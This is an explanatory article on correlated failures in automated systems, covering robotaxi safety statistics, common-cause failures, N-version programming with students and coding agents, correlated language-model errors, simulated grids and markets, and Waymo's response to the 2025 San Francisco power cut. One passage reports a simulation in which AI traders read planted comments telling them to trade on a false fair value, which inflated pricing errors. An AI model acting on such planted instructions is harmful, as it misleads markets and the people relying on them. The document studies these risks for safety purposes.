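| Period | Crashes expected at the old rate | Actual crashes | Excess compared with normal random variation |
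|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 216 | 232 | About 1 times |
| New release only | 16 | 32 | 4 times |

Over the whole record, the company's advantage over human drivers falls from 80% to 79%, too small a change to notice. Counting crashes separately for each release makes the doubling obvious. But 16 extra crashes happen before the evidence is that strong, so companies also need to watch for near misses and traffic violations, which are more frequent.

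Tesla's comparisons are more contentious. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and called the data behind Tesla's safety claims for FSD weak and misleading. When a driver supervising FSD brakes in time to prevent a crash the software would have caused, that crash is not counted, so a low crash rate may be due as much to good drivers as to the software.

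## Can one hidden fault affect many systems at once?

People add backup servers, duplicated processors and second meters because they expect the copy to work when the original fails. A backup gives much less protection than it seems to if both can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a control room has two alarm systems, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of action when the operators need it. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a bad update. The chance of losing both becomes:

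0.05 × 1/10,000 + (0.95 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 200,000

That is about 500 times as often. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so adding more copies barely helps:

| Arrangement | Chance that every system fails |
|---|---|
| Two systems, no shared causes | 1 in 100 million |
| Two systems, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 200,000 |
| Three systems, 5% of failures shared by all | 1 in 200,000 |
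| Two systems, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | 1 in 2 million |
| Two systems, 1% of failures shared | 1 in 1 million |

If a control room relies on two systems that each fail once in 10,000 trials, and their failures are unrelated, it will lose both about once in 100 million trials. If even one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause that disables both systems, it will lose both twice as often. Testing can't realistically rule out so small a share, because showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

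Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the systems look separate. When FirstEnergy's backup server took over in 2003, it also took over the stalled alarm program. Two forecasting models from different companies may read the same weather feed, and two trading agents with different names may query the same language model.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An obvious remedy is to have a different person write each copy. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification but weren't allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 test cases.

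On a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been unrelated. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Four students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were shared between the universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

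AI coding agents also share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs had calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Several of the agent systems made this mistake, but no program from OpenAI's Codex failed any of these tests.

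Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Voting did little to correct mistakes that the programs shared. The 32% of trios that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures each.

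Similar overlaps appear when language models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that checks another's work will therefore miss many of the errors that both make.

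*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But this measure exaggerates the similarity because it subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

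### How an update reaches a whole fleet

Cars that run the same software release share any fault in it. Waymo's flooded-road recall covered 3,791 vehicles, although the incident behind it involved one. A company that can repair thousands of cars in a day through a remote update can also send them a faulty update just as quickly.

Companies limit this risk by releasing updates in stages. They install a new version on a small part of the fleet, compare its behaviour with the old version's, and expand the release if nothing looks wrong. If something does, they roll back to the previous version.

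The farther the cars in a rollout stage drive, the more likely a fault is to appear. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and a new release contains a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles on average.

| Share of fleet with the new release | Miles a week | Chance that the fault appears within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 18% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 86% |
| 100% | 2 million | Nearly 100%, with about 20 events |

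A company that spent one week at 1% would probably not see the fault. It would have to stay at 1% for 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Somebody must also recognise the event as a fault, which is difficult if the car reports nothing.

Staged release works best on frequent, obvious faults, such as a crash at startup. It misses faults whose trigger doesn't occur during the trial. A trial in July includes few school buses, and a trial in a dry month includes few floods. Staged release can also miss problems that appear only when the whole fleet behaves the same way at once, because a few dozen cars are too few to crowd each other.

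Rolling back to an earlier version restores the software but not the data that the faulty version changed, so a trading firm would still have the wrong entries in its ledger. The earlier version may also have the same fault, as with the flooded roads, where the recall reached back four years. Or it may have a different fault, as happened at Knight Capital.

Companies have less time to test security repairs, because attackers can exploit a known weakness until it is fixed. In July 2026 the Bank of England judged that AI would probably force financial firms to update their software more often, and warned that the updates could disrupt operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

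### RAND's simulated grid

Systems can also harm each other when none of them contains a fault. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), simulates a grid as a game between generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Each operator pursues its own interest, but all incur a heavy penalty when supply and demand don't match.

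At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a communication failure has cut that operator off. The operator usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally picks a poor one. The researchers gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might bring: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures, or a stronger tendency to pick the best option. They tested each advantage with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI operators, ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, and measured the total welfare of all operators.

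Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble. Operators with AI could jump to any level of output or demand, while those without it could move only a little from their current level.

| AI operators of each kind | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Welfare rises slowly to near its best value, which is about zero |
| 3 | Welfare rises faster and stays fairly stable |
| 6 or more | Welfare rises faster still, but a growing number of runs fall towards a much worse state, at about −4.5 million |

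An operator that can make any move will sometimes make a large bad one, and the next operator may be unable to compensate. Operators with a narrow range of moves could make only small mistakes, so they acted as a buffer. With the AI operators also restricted to small moves, the grid settled at about −970,000, safer than the worst state but far below the best.

The result is better evidence about large moves than about AI, since no learned model made any decisions. In the researchers' version of the original game, where every operator had the full range of choices, many runs also reached the bad state, and none of those recovered. The simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or spreading blackouts, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study on which they based it. The result reasonably supports limiting how far an automated operator may change its output in one step,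 but it can't show how many AI operators a real grid could tolerate.

### Do similar AI models trade alike?

In a market, many traders' mistakes normally cancel out, because some buy too much while others sell too much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe what happens when they don't. If N traders' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

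(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding traders shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but leaves ρ × σ² unchanged. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and fair value didn't explain. Averaging more models never reduced the variance of this part below about half that of a single model.

More capable models made more strongly correlated trades, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. The comparison uses only 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so the trend is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

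The researchers then simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders kept the price closer to fair value. In another version, every AI trader read eight comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. But the comments also told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. Each market also contained copies of only one model.

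Wang and Saxena found that agents could worsen a crash without any false news. In their simulation, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when they added 400 agents that sold as prices fell. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model removed the effect.

By contrast, *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that trading agents often reached different decisions under identical market conditions. Differences between agents don't guarantee a stable market, though. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets that mixed several language models sometimes swung widely with no outside shock. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses. This seems right because the results depend heavily on what the agents read.

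The danger has not yet been tested in real markets, because few firms let AI act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but warns that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales if they respond to the same information, even when each works as intended.

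The Bank of England is studying this in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that deputy governor Sarah Breeden has also raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a whole market. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. The areas Business Quarter lists, such as testing and incident management, mostly concern activity within one firm, whereas correlated trading arises between firms.

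### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The harm came from this fallback behaviour, not from a silent malfunction.

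Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that staff responses were delayed. These delays added to the congestion.

A small overload is enough to leave self-driving cars waiting minutes for remote help. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive four. If a power cut raises the number to 12, the backlog grows by two a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait six minutes, perhaps in the middle of an intersection.

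Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one car but works badly when hundreds do it at once, much as the market makers' pauses did in the 2010 flash crash. The same dark traffic signals affected all the cars, which also relied on the same limited supply of human help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car separately.

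Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so a car that misjudges an intersection is more likely to act on the mistake.

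Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that after Waymo's robotaxis responded poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be harder to handle because it might cut the mobile network that connects the cars to remote staff.

### Is it worth using different models and suppliers?

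Suppose 20 grid operators all use one supplier's software, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. If half of them switch to an equally reliable competitor, the chance that at least one supplier has a serious fault rises to about 2%. The chance that all 20 are affected falls from 1% to about 0.06%, assuming that 5% of serious faults are common to both suppliers. The expected number of affected operators stays the same.

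Splitting the market between software suppliers is worthwhile if the grid can survive losing half its control-room software but not all of it. Each operator gains little from the split, and has to train staff and exchange data with neighbours that use a different system. A regulator has more reason than any single company to care about the effect on the whole grid.

Using two different programs inside one system costs more than using one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing several independent versions of a program used to multiply its cost by about the number of versions, and that language models have made this much cheaper. Language models haven't reduced the cost of testing as much. If a system has three components with two versions of each, engineers have eight combinations to test, and updating one version affects four of them.

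The system also needs a safe response when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs differed, and neither system had to determine which program was right.

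A second model trained on similar data may be a poor safeguard against a learned model's mistakes. A conventional calculation that uses different measurements is less likely to make the same mistakes, and a fixed limit on orders or changes in output is easier to test than either. The limit can't correct a wrong decision, but it can reduce the damage even when every model makes the same one.
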